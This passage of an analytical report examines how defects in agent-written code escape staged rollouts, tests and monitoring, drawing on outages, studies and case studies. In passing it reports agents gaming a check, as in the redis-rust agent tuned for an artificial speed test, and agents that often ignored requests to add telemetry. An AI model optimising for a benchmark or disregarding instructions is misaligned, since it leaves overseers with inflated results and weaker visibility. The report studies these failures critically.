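Even a migration that deletes nothing can be hard to reverse. *Post mortem* (Ayush, 2026) describes an outage at the software company Autumn, where engineers changed the collation (the rules for comparing and sorting text) of two tables in the production database. Queries soon began to fail. The engineers identified the problem within five minutes, but active queries held locks on the tables, and attempts to change them back repeatedly ended in deadlock, where operations wait for each other and none can finish. About 10% of requests failed over an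 hour or more.

### The Microsoft 365 outage

Rollback also depends on knowing which change to reverse. That change is hard to identify when the defect is latent, meaning that it does no harm until particular conditions occur. In November 2026, a latent defect disrupted Microsoft 365, Microsoft's email and office services, for almost a day.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the company's final account, traces the outage to a Windows defect on gateway servers, which handle users' connections to Exchange Online, its email and calendar service. The defect came from a fix that Microsoft wrote for these servers, according to a summary by Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Standard versions of Windows didn't have the defect. Microsoft began releasing the fix in July and extended it worldwide over several weeks without seeing any problems.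 It then ran everywhere for more than three months.

Three conditions combined to trigger the defect on 12 November. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the chat and meeting service Teams had moved to the same gateways, and North American traffic was at its peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal and says it would not have caused a disruption without the defect. About 14% of capacity was missing, so each remaining server had about 16% more work even before the Teams traffic arrived. (Lamanna's earlier summary blamed the missing capacity on an unrelated issue from the previous day.)

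The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, going by the times in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), although some users had partial or intermittent access. The other times in the table come from El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), which describes the final report, and Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*, which quotes the preliminary one.

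| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, 01:07 | An automated system moves Teams traffic to the gateway that also serves Exchange Online |
| Before the main outage | Isolated servers fail in some regions |
| 16:20 | The outage begins, and engineers receive a high-priority alert at about the same time |
| Less than two hours later | More than 80% of servers have stopped responding |
| 19:20 | Engineers establish that traffic hasn't risen and that many servers are unavailable |
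| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers have reversed the faulty change on part of the capacity |
| 16:10 | The impact on users ends |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

The isolated failures were an early sign of the defect, although a company with so many servers probably loses a few every day.

The defect caused lock contention, in which tasks have to wait for something that only one can use at a time. Requests piled up until servers stopped responding. Microsoft's traffic system then sent users to other servers, which normally keeps a service running, but here the extra load made those servers more likely to fail too. If a service loses 80% of its servers and its traffic stays the same, each remaining server gets five times its usual load. El Cronista applies the 80% figure only to North America, while Lamanna's summary seems to cover the whole gateway.

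Microsoft had divided the gateway into thousands of units, partly to contain such failures. A separate issue, which Lamanna didn't describe, prevented this from working, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*.

Microsoft's load tests missed the defect because they used different traffic and ran mostly on weaker servers with fewer processor cores. More cores can make lock contention worse, because more tasks can compete for the same lock at once. Testing on weak hardware, though usually the cautious choice, can therefore miss problems that appear on faster machines.

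The staged release missed the defect because the fix caused no visible trouble under the conditions at the time. By November the fix was on every server, so Microsoft had no control group left and the gradual rollout did nothing to reduce the harm.

Rollback tools work best on recent changes. Lamanna said that Microsoft's usual tools, including feature flags, couldn't quickly reverse a change that was several months old. The engineers also had to find the defect first. Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours* reports that Microsoft initially blamed "elevated load". The engineers took three hours to rule out a rise in traffic. The latest change to the gateway's load, the move of Teams traffic, was routine and had helped expose the defect.

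Engineers eventually built an update that restored the earlier code. They had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and return it to service. Restored servers often failed again under the backlog of waiting users and email. The engineers therefore repaired servers in large groups, in some cases more than half of a region's servers together, and brought traffic back gradually.

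Outside mail servers kept trying to deliver the emails, Microsoft extended its own retry period from 24 to 48 hours, and it found no permanently lost business messages. Other harm was harder to reverse. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that hospitals in Britain cancelled some operations, and cites an outside estimate of about $7 billion in losses.

Microsoft ruled out AI as a cause, first in a public statement on 13 November and again, according to El Cronista, in the final report. The outage is therefore evidence about the limits of staged release, not the quality of agent-written code. But a latent defect in agent-written code could pass through the same stages just as easily.

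The release system can have a latent defect too. In 2020, Microsoft prepared an update to Azure AD, which handles logins to its services. According to TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week*, such updates normally went first to a test group with no customer data, then to Microsoft staff, and then to customers, over several days. A defect in the release system sent this one to every group at once. The defect also corrupted the data that automatic rollback needed, so engineers had to reverse the update by hand.

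### Security holes

Users notice outages even when monitoring misses them. During a 14-hour outage in 2018, part of Microsoft's login system stopped processing requests while the monitoring showed everything was working, according to TechWorld's *Därför strejkade Office 365*. Both users and monitoring can miss security holes, because the software works correctly for everyone who uses it as intended.

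Suppose an agent rewrites a store's order history page and leaves out the check that an order belongs to the person requesting it. Customers follow links to their own orders, so they see the right pages. The canary shows no extra errors, and a shadow deployment returns the same responses as the old version because the copied requests are all legitimate.

An attacker then changes the order number in the URL and sees a stranger's name and address. Every such request returns a success code. At ten requests a second, which adds only 1% to the service's traffic, the attacker can copy 864,000 orders in a day. The usual metrics may therefore look healthy during the attack.

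Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, looked for security holes in agent-written code that had passed its tests. They gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent frameworks, the programs that organise a model's work. In 85 of the tasks the agent had to write a secure version of insecure code, and in the other 65 it had to repair a known flaw from an open-source project. This produced 1,030 usable runs.

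The researchers first checked that the code parsed and passed the available functional tests. They then ran Bandit, a program that searches Python code for known security problems, and calculated a risk score from patterns such as user input in the same patch as a dangerous operation. These two steps flagged 252 patches that had passed the tests. One researcher reviewed all of them and confirmed 170 as "silent failures", the paper's term for insecure code that passes its tests. A second researcher independently classified 35 of the flagged patches as real, partly fixed or false alarms, and agreed with the first on 28.

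| What the agent did | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a necessary defence | 82 | Kept a dangerous operation from the original code |
| Introduced a new weakness | 52 | Wrote a password or signing key into the code |
| Added an incomplete defence | 36 | Checked file paths as plain text, which an attacker could get around |

In one task, an agent had to repair code that built a command from outside input and ran it. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but the code still ran the command. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs. Production monitoring has the same weakness because nearly all customers send harmless inputs too.

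The 170 cases are 16.5% of the runs, but this isn't an estimate of how often agents write insecure code, because the researchers chose many of the tasks expecting them to be revealing, and every agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small model well behind current ones. The count also leaves out any security flaw that neither Bandit nor the risk score flagged.

Different frameworks often failed in the same way. On 26 tasks, at least three frameworks left the same type of weakness, and these cases account for 107 of the 170. Since the frameworks all used the same model and similar instructions, the study can't separate the model's influence from that of the tasks. Even so, the overlap is a reason not to treat agreement between agents that share a model as independent evidence.

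Some frameworks included a second agent as a reviewer, which rarely flagged the security problem in the confirmed cases. But those 170 cases exclude any problem that a reviewer caught and the agent then fixed, so they can't be used to estimate what share of problems reviewers catch.

### Errors that nobody reports

An incorrect result can also go unnoticed if the error is too small, or the result too plausible, for anyone to question. Suppose an agent changes the order service to round sales tax up on each item instead of once per order, and the average customer pays 1p too much. Few people would check, but at 1,000 orders a second the shop would overcharge its customers by a total of £864,000 a day.

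A canary would be slow to reveal this. If order values have a standard deviation of £15, the team would need about 35 million orders in each group to reliably detect a 1p difference in the average. A 1% canary would take 41 days to receive that many. A shadow deployment would show the difference on the first affected order, if the old version calculated the tax correctly.

Customers can check a price, but a sales forecast that is 3% too low because of a bug looks as reasonable as a correct one, and the shop may never find out why it keeps running out of stock. Such errors are hard to count because any count has to start with the ones somebody found.

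An error can also be obvious to the people it affects but too rare across all customers to trigger an alert. Suppose a new order page doesn't work with screen readers, which read web pages aloud to blind people, and 1 customer in 2,000 uses one. Even if each failed attempt produced an error, the service's error rate would be only 0.05%. With a 99.9% target, that is a burn rate of 0.5, half the threshold of the slowest ticket alert.

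In practice there may be no errors, because these customers can't press the button that sends the order. The service receives 30 fewer orders a minute out of 60,000, which is much less than the normal variation. The indicator doesn't change, because it counts only requests that arrive.

Separate measurements for small groups are noisy, and the shop has to know which groups to measure. It probably doesn't record which customers are blind, and many of those customers wouldn't want it to. A screen reader test before release would find this fault in minutes, if somebody thought to run one.

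### What other safeguards leave uncovered

The Microsoft case shows that a few months without failures is weak evidence that a release has no latent defects. The simplest response is to monitor for longer, but that can take years. Suppose a defect appears only when two independent conditions occur on the same day, one that occurs on 1 day in 50 and another on 1 day in 20. They coincide on 1 day in 1,000. In 100 days, the team has less than a 10% chance of seeing them together, and it would need about eight years for a 95% chance.

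The team could keep the old version on a few machines for months after a release. If the new version then failed, the machines with the old version might keep working, which would point to the cause and give the team a version to roll back to. But a team that releases 60 times a day can't do this for every release. It would have to choose the riskiest changes in advance, and it could miss one that looked safe, as Microsoft's fix did.

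Testing on more kinds of hardware would address the gap in Microsoft's load tests. A network outage in January 2023 had a similar cause. ZDNET's *That big Microsoft 365, Teams, and Outlook outage?* reports that engineers gave one router in Microsoft's wide-area network a command that made it send messages to all the others. While the other routers recalculated their routes, they couldn't forward traffic properly. The command behaves differently on different devices, and Microsoft hadn't fully vetted it on that router.

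Covering every combination of conditions quickly requires many load tests. Five machine types, four traffic patterns and three levels of missing capacity require 60. These tests still cover only the conditions that somebody thought to vary.

Microsoft could have used fault injection to take 14% of the gateway's capacity offline and move the Teams traffic during a busy hour, with engineers ready to reverse both. If that had triggered the defect, it would have disrupted some users, but probably for much less than a day. The right combination is hard to choose, because 20 possible conditions form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Ordinary fault injection also won't reveal a missing security check, because it simulates breakdowns rather than attacks.

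Microsoft's planned changes are mainly meant to contain the next failure. Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026) reports that the company will change how it redistributes traffic, make its failure zones smaller, divide the gateway's capacity and change how Teams responds to failures. If a service consists of 20 groups of servers that never take each other's traffic, a failure in one group affects about 5% of users. But the other groups can't serve those users, even when they have spare capacity. A boundary that has never had to contain a failure may also have a latent defect.

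For database migrations, a team can make the change in steps that it can reverse. To split the customer's name into two fields, for example, the shop could proceed like this:

1. Add the new fields and keep the old one.
2. Write each new or changed name to both the old and new fields.
3. Copy the existing names into the new fields.
4. Switch the code to read the new fields.
5. Delete the old field a few weeks later.

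The team can go back at any point before the last step, deletion, which is irreversible. A defect that appears only after several months will appear too late. The method also requires more work and more releases, and an agent told to finish a migration quickly may combine the steps.

A delay can make other actions reversible for a while. The shop can hide deleted orders for 30 days before erasing them, or hold refunds for an hour before sending them, though customers then wait longer for their money. The delay helps only if a check finds the error in time. It doesn't help with a leak, which is complete as soon as the data leave the system.

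For actions that can't be reversed, the evidence has to come before the release. The strongest kind is a formal proof, a mathematical demonstration that the code meets a specification for every possible input. An attempt to prove that the order service never confirms an order without a payment would fail at the `except` branch, before any timeout occurred. But a proof covers only what the specification states, and it depends on assumptions about the rest of the system. A proof that the gateways handled connections correctly could have missed Microsoft's defect, which appeared only when many requests competed on a machine with many cores. Proofs also take so much effort that few teams could provide one for every release.

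Security scanners take much less work. In the study by Bai and colleagues, about two-thirds of the patches flagged by Bandit and the risk score had real weaknesses, so the number of false alarms is manageable for a scan before release. But the study doesn't show how many weaknesses the tools missed, and a scanner that looks for dangerous operations may not detect that the order page lacks an ownership check.

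A person can review the few changes that delete data, send money or give new people access to records. Permissions should enforce this review, so that an order service can't delete a table or send an unusually large refund without approval. The reviewer needs to see the likely effect as well as the code. A trial run of a clean-up job on a copy of the database might show that it would delete 400 million orders, which is much easier to notice than a mistake in the condition that selects them.

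This kind of review depends on recognising which changes can have irreversible effects, and some of those changes look harmless. For example, an agent might add a log statement that records the whole order whenever a ledger write times out. If the order includes the customer's card number and the shop sends its logs to an outside company, the first timeout discloses the card number to that company, and the shop can't undo the disclosure.

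## What has been measured where agents write much of the code

People also write log statements that leak card numbers, so a team deciding how far to trust agent-written code needs to know whether it fails more often after release than human-written code. The team also needs to know whether production signals catch the failures. Several organisations have published figures on how failures change as companies use more AI. Most of these organisations count incidents, which are outages and other faults serious enough for engineers to record and respond to.

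### DORA's survey

DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) is a Google research programme that studies how companies deliver software. The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) draws on survey responses from nearly 5,000 technology professionals and more than 100 hours of qualitative data. More use of AI was associated with higher throughput (roughly how fast and how often a team releases changes) but also with lower stability.

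The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) explains that DORA measures stability with two ratios:

change failure rate = failed deployments / all deployments

rework rate = unplanned deployments caused by production issues / all deployments

The agent's order service would not raise either ratio until somebody noticed the missing payments. The emergency fix would then count as one unplanned deployment, however many payments the shop had lost.

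DORA expresses the effects of AI in standard deviations. Its lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that the improvements were not huge. The survey also can't show that AI caused the instability, as Bhati (2026) points out in *Beyond Code Generation*, a review of research on coding agents. A company under pressure to release faster might both adopt AI and accept more failures.

In June 2026, Google published findings from another DORA report, on the return on investment in AI coding tools. According to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026), the report describes a temporary drop in productivity when companies adopt AI, partly because developers have much more code to review.

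### Faros's incident counts

Faros sells a platform that measures engineering work and AI spending, so it can use companies' own records instead of survey answers. Its *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) covers two years of data from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters when the team used AI least with the two when it used AI most. Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* (2026) gives some results from a newer Faros report, which covers the latest 12 months.

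| Measure | Change in the two-year data | Change in the latest 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% | +14.5% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% | +125.4% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% | +43.9% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% | +71.8% |
| Pull requests merged without review | +31.3% | +76.3% |

Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the 242.7% figure, which has attracted the most attention, is a ratio and not a probability. This corrects the report, which presents the figure as a more than threefold rise in the probability that a merged change causes an incident. One pull request can be linked to several incidents, and not every incident comes from the latest merge. The Microsoft 365 outage, for example, came from a fix that had been running worldwide for more than three months.

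The 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the report. If monthly incidents rose by only 57.9%, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half. But Faros reports that each developer merged 16.2% more of them. If the number of developers stayed the same, incidents per pull request should have risen by only about 36% (1.579/1.162). Faros may have used different companies for different measures, since it required data from only six companies for each. Or it may have averaged the teams' percentage changes, in which case a few teams that started with almost no incidents could dominate the average. In either case, 242.7% would not be a good forecast for a typical team.

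The newer figures are more consistent with each other. Monthly incidents slightly more than doubled and incidents per pull request rose by 14.5%, which implies about twice as many pull requests. Faros concludes that the quality of individual changes has stabilised. However, many teams already used AI heavily at the start of those 12 months, so the baseline may include harm from earlier AI use.

Larger pull requests account for some of the deterioration. In the two-year data, bugs per pull request rose by 28.7% while the average pull request grew by 51.3%, so the rate of bugs per changed line fell by roughly 15%. In the newer data it fell by about 16%. Faros leaves a proper analysis by size to a future report.

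In the two-year data, AI agents independently opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests. The data therefore mostly cover people using AI tools, including agents that edit code as a developer directs them, and don't show what happens when agents work unsupervised.

### Surveys by companies that sell tools

New Relic sells monitoring software, Undo and Lightrun sell debugging tools, and Qodo sells code review tools. All four have published surveys about failures in AI-written code. The table draws on New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026), Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident*, and news articles about the other two surveys. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), written for the website LeadDev, covers Undo's report, and *AI code still needs production debugging, report finds* (Knowles, 2026)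 covers Lightrun's.

| Company | Who answered | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| New Relic | 200 US technology decision-makers, managers and above | 78% report more production incidents tied to AI code |
| Undo, in Stokel-Walker | 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies | 81% had an incident linked to AI coding tools in the last six months |
| Qodo | 500 US engineers and engineering leaders | 89% have had at least one AI-related incident |
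| Lightrun, in Knowles | 200 operations leaders in the US, UK and EU | 43% of AI-generated code needs manual debugging in production |

These percentages would be high even if AI wrote code exactly as reliably as people. In New Relic's survey, 67% of respondents said AI generates or significantly rewrites between 51% and 75% of their organisation's weekly code. Suppose AI writes 60% of a company's code and the company has two incidents in six months, each caused by one piece of code. If AI code and human code are equally likely to fail, there is an 84% chance that AI code caused at least one of the incidents (1 − 0.4²). To show that AI code is worse, a survey would have to report how many incidents each kind of code caused and how much of each kind there was.

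In New Relic's survey, 94% of respondents also said that AI code was better than human-written code at the time of review. They may be right, and the extra incidents may come from a larger number of changes. New Relic, which sells monitoring software, argues instead that AI code looks better than it is. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. The heading "78% more incidents" on the report's web page is misleading, because 78% is the share of respondents who reported an increase, not the size of the increase. New Relic also claims that AI code has about 1.7 times as many critical runtime problems as human code, but gives no source.

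In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani finds such results persuasive because they come from organisations with no shared agenda, several of them commercial rivals. But many of these companies sell ways to find faults, so they all benefit if customers worry about AI code. Their results also differ. Opsera (2026), which sells software-delivery tools, analysed data from more than 250,000 developers and reports that AI reduces the number of bugs that escape testing, but that AI code has 15% to 18% more security vulnerabilities per line.

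### More changes or worse changes

He and colleagues (July 2026) found that pull requests per developer rose to 2.09 times their baseline while the rate of reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) stayed flat. This suggests that individual changes didn't get worse, but developers who merge twice as many changes and revert the same share also revert twice as many. Customers are affected by the total number of failures, and a service's error budget doesn't grow when its team releases more often. Faros's newer figures show much the same pattern, as incidents per pull request rose slightly and incidents per month more than doubled.

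The change failure rate also depends on how many commits each release contains. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, cited by Bhati, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and estimate that coding tools up to and including autonomous agents increased commits by 180% but releases by only 30%. If all the commits end up in releases, the average release contains about 2.15 times as many as before. Suppose each commit has an independent 1% chance of causing a failure. A release with 10 commits then fails 9.6% of the time, and one with 21.5 commits fails 19.4% of the time. DORA's change failure rate would roughly double, even though each commit is as safe as before. This could explain why DORA found lower stability while He and colleagues found flat revert rates, though the two studied different things in different years.

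A flat revert rate is weak evidence about silent failures. Nobody reverts the order service's change until somebody discovers the missing payments. Agents also make it easier to fix a defect with a new change, so teams may revert less often than they used to. The revert rate could then stay flat while the defect rate rises.

### Linking a change to its failure

The software blogger paddo (2026) notes in *The Rollback Is the Product* that neither New Relic nor Faros pairs a reviewed change with its later failure. The DORA survey and the other companies' surveys don't either. They compare teams or periods, or ask people for their impressions.

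Suppose a team merges 100 human-written changes a month and 2 of them cause incidents. A year after adopting coding agents, it merges 100 human-written and 100 agent-written changes a month, and 8 of the 200 cause incidents. The extra six may come from the agents' code. They may also come from the human-written code, because reviewers now have half as much time for each change and may be missing more mistakes. The team can't tell which from the monthly totals, and the two causes need different remedies.

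To separate these explanations, a company would have to record who wrote each change, which release included it, and which change caused each incident. It would then compare agent and human changes of similar size and risk. Reverts provide part of this record, because each one identifies the change it undoes. But a team may revert a change that didn't fail, and a revert doesn't measure how much harm the change caused. Microsoft's Gandalf, which traces faults in Azure to particular deployments, could supply another part. Authorship may be the hardest part to record, because developers often edit an agent's code before merging it.

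Incident counts also depend on how well a team monitors its software. If two teams run the same faulty agent-written order service and only one checks its orders against the ledger, that team records an incident and the other records none. Comparing their incident counts would make the code look worse at the team with the better check.

None of these studies compares teams that use canaries or invariant checks with similar teams that don't, so they can't show whether production signals catch more of the agents' mistakes. DORA and Faros do address a related question, whether good engineering practices in general offer protection, but they disagree. DeBellis and colleagues describe AI as an amplifier of both the strengths of high-performing organisations and the problems of struggling ones. Faros found the same deterioration in organisations with mature practices as in the rest, and argues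 that DORA's survey answers lag behind events. But Faros measures percentage changes. A team that goes from one incident a month to three has a larger percentage increase than a team that goes from 10 to 20, yet it still has far fewer incidents.

Better evidence that production checks can stop many releases comes from the payments company Stripe, though it isn't about AI-written code. paddo reports that Stripe deployed its payments software 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those deployments (18%) because they failed checks. The service's reliability stayed above 99.999%. Stripe hasn't disclosed how many rollbacks were false alarms, so the number of bad releases the checks stopped is unknown.

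Teams can also ask agents to make their code easier to monitor. In New Relic's survey, 78% of teams frequently or always ask AI tools to include logging and other telemetry. Such requests were much rarer in the open-source projects that Ouatiti and colleagues studied, and agents often ignored them.

### The Amazon outages

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported on an internal Amazon briefing about a series of outages. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, the briefing described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and linked them to "Gen-AI assisted changes". One of the causes it listed was new uses of generative AI, for which Amazon had not yet fully established safeguards.

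Amazon spokesperson Maxine Tagay disputed the role of AI in the outages. In IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code*, she says that only one was related to AI, that none involved AI-generated code, and that AWS was not involved.

The two accounts differ partly in what they cover. An engineer who follows an AI tool's bad advice and changes a setting by hand has made an AI-assisted change that contains no AI-written code. This could explain why Amazon denies that AI-written code was involved, but not why the briefing described a trend when the spokesperson counted one case. Outsiders would need a list of the incidents and the change that caused each one to settle the question.

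According to The Decoder, Amazon now requires junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. The rule adds a review before release, but it doesn't help Amazon detect a defect sooner or limit the harm once the defect is in production.

A senior reviewer who knows how payments work might well notice the empty `except` branch in the order service. But if a team makes 60 AI-assisted changes a day and each takes 20 minutes to review, the reviews take 20 hours a day, the full working time of two or three senior engineers.

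### A healthcare platform written by agents

Case studies can show which checks worked in a particular system, but not how often agents' code fails. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a platform that a healthcare practice uses for scheduling, payroll and note-taking. Claude models wrote the code under the direction of the platform's operator, who has no formal training in software engineering and couldn't have written it herself. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and examined six months of project records.

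The operator couldn't usefully read the code, so she controlled what went into production. After each change passed the project's tests, a separate agent reviewed it without seeing the conversation in which the first agent wrote it. The operator then tried the change in staging, a private copy of the system for testing, and decided whether to release it. The agents had no access to production data.

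Staging worked well for behaviour that she could see, such as whether a page did what she had asked for. She didn't trust a test just because it passed, so she had failures recreated deliberately and confirmed that the right test failed each time. Ferris and Bonilla later compared the project's checks with four outside security standards that nobody had consulted when building the checks. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items, but this doesn't show that the platform was secure.

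The monitoring of less visible parts of the system failed in several ways:

- Several backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running and reported no failure.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result. If 20 of 100 checks crash, 76 pass and 4 fail, such a report shows 95% even though only 76% of the checks passed.
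- A monitor mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the service.

The backup monitors had the same flaw as an order service that treats a success code as proof of payment. Testing a backup properly requires restoring it and comparing the data. The incomplete report closely resembles a fault in the AI assistant Wu studied, where a summary counted failed checks but not crashed ones. Both projects had a single operator using Claude, so the similarity may be weak evidence about larger teams. The disruptive repair did the most harm, which supports Wu's decision to restrict an automatic audit to reporting.

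Ferris and Bonilla don't claim that this way of working reduced the number of defects. The reviewing agents also came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same things.

### Simulation and shadow traffic at Datadog

In Datadog's *Closing the verification loop*, Keles, Menon and colleagues describe how engineers at the company, which sells monitoring software, had agents build two systems and relied mainly on automated checks instead of code review. People chose the conditions each system had to satisfy, strengthened the checks and approved changes to the architecture. The agents wrote the code and revised it whenever a check failed.

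The smaller project, redis-rust, imitates Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory. Claude Code produced a working version within hours. It compiled and passed its tests, but many details were subtly wrong, including error messages that differed from Redis's. The engineers added stricter checks one at a time, each in response to a defect that the existing checks had missed.

In staging, redis-rust then ran as a shadow of a real Redis cluster, with the same workload. Its response times were similar, but it used eight times as much memory, partly because the agent had tuned it for an artificial speed test. The agent read the memory figures and cut its memory use by 87%, to about the same level as Redis.

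A more dangerous defect appeared in Helix, a system that stores streams of messages for other programs to read. Helix removed messages from memory before it had safely written them to disk. If the disk failed at that moment, Helix never retried the write and the messages were lost. The engineers found this with deterministic simulation testing, which runs the real code with a simulated clock and injected faults. Each run takes about five seconds, and a numbered seed determines everything that happens in it, so an agent can replay a failure exactly. The engineers started with 500 seeds for each component and later ran 10 million across all components.

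Tests of the whole system also required that every message Helix acknowledged could later be read. This is the same kind of condition as requiring a ledger entry for every confirmed order.

Keles and colleagues estimate that writing such conditions takes two to three times the mental effort of writing the code itself, though they say the benefit is immediate. They acknowledge that incomplete conditions can create false confidence, and propose using production telemetry to find the gaps. Their results can't show how well that works, because both complete systems ran only in staging. Helix handled about 10,000 messages a second there, with an average write delay of 22.2 milliseconds, compared with 116 for the existing system. These figures measure speed, and Keles and colleagues don't report how many defects the simulations missed and the telemetry later caught.
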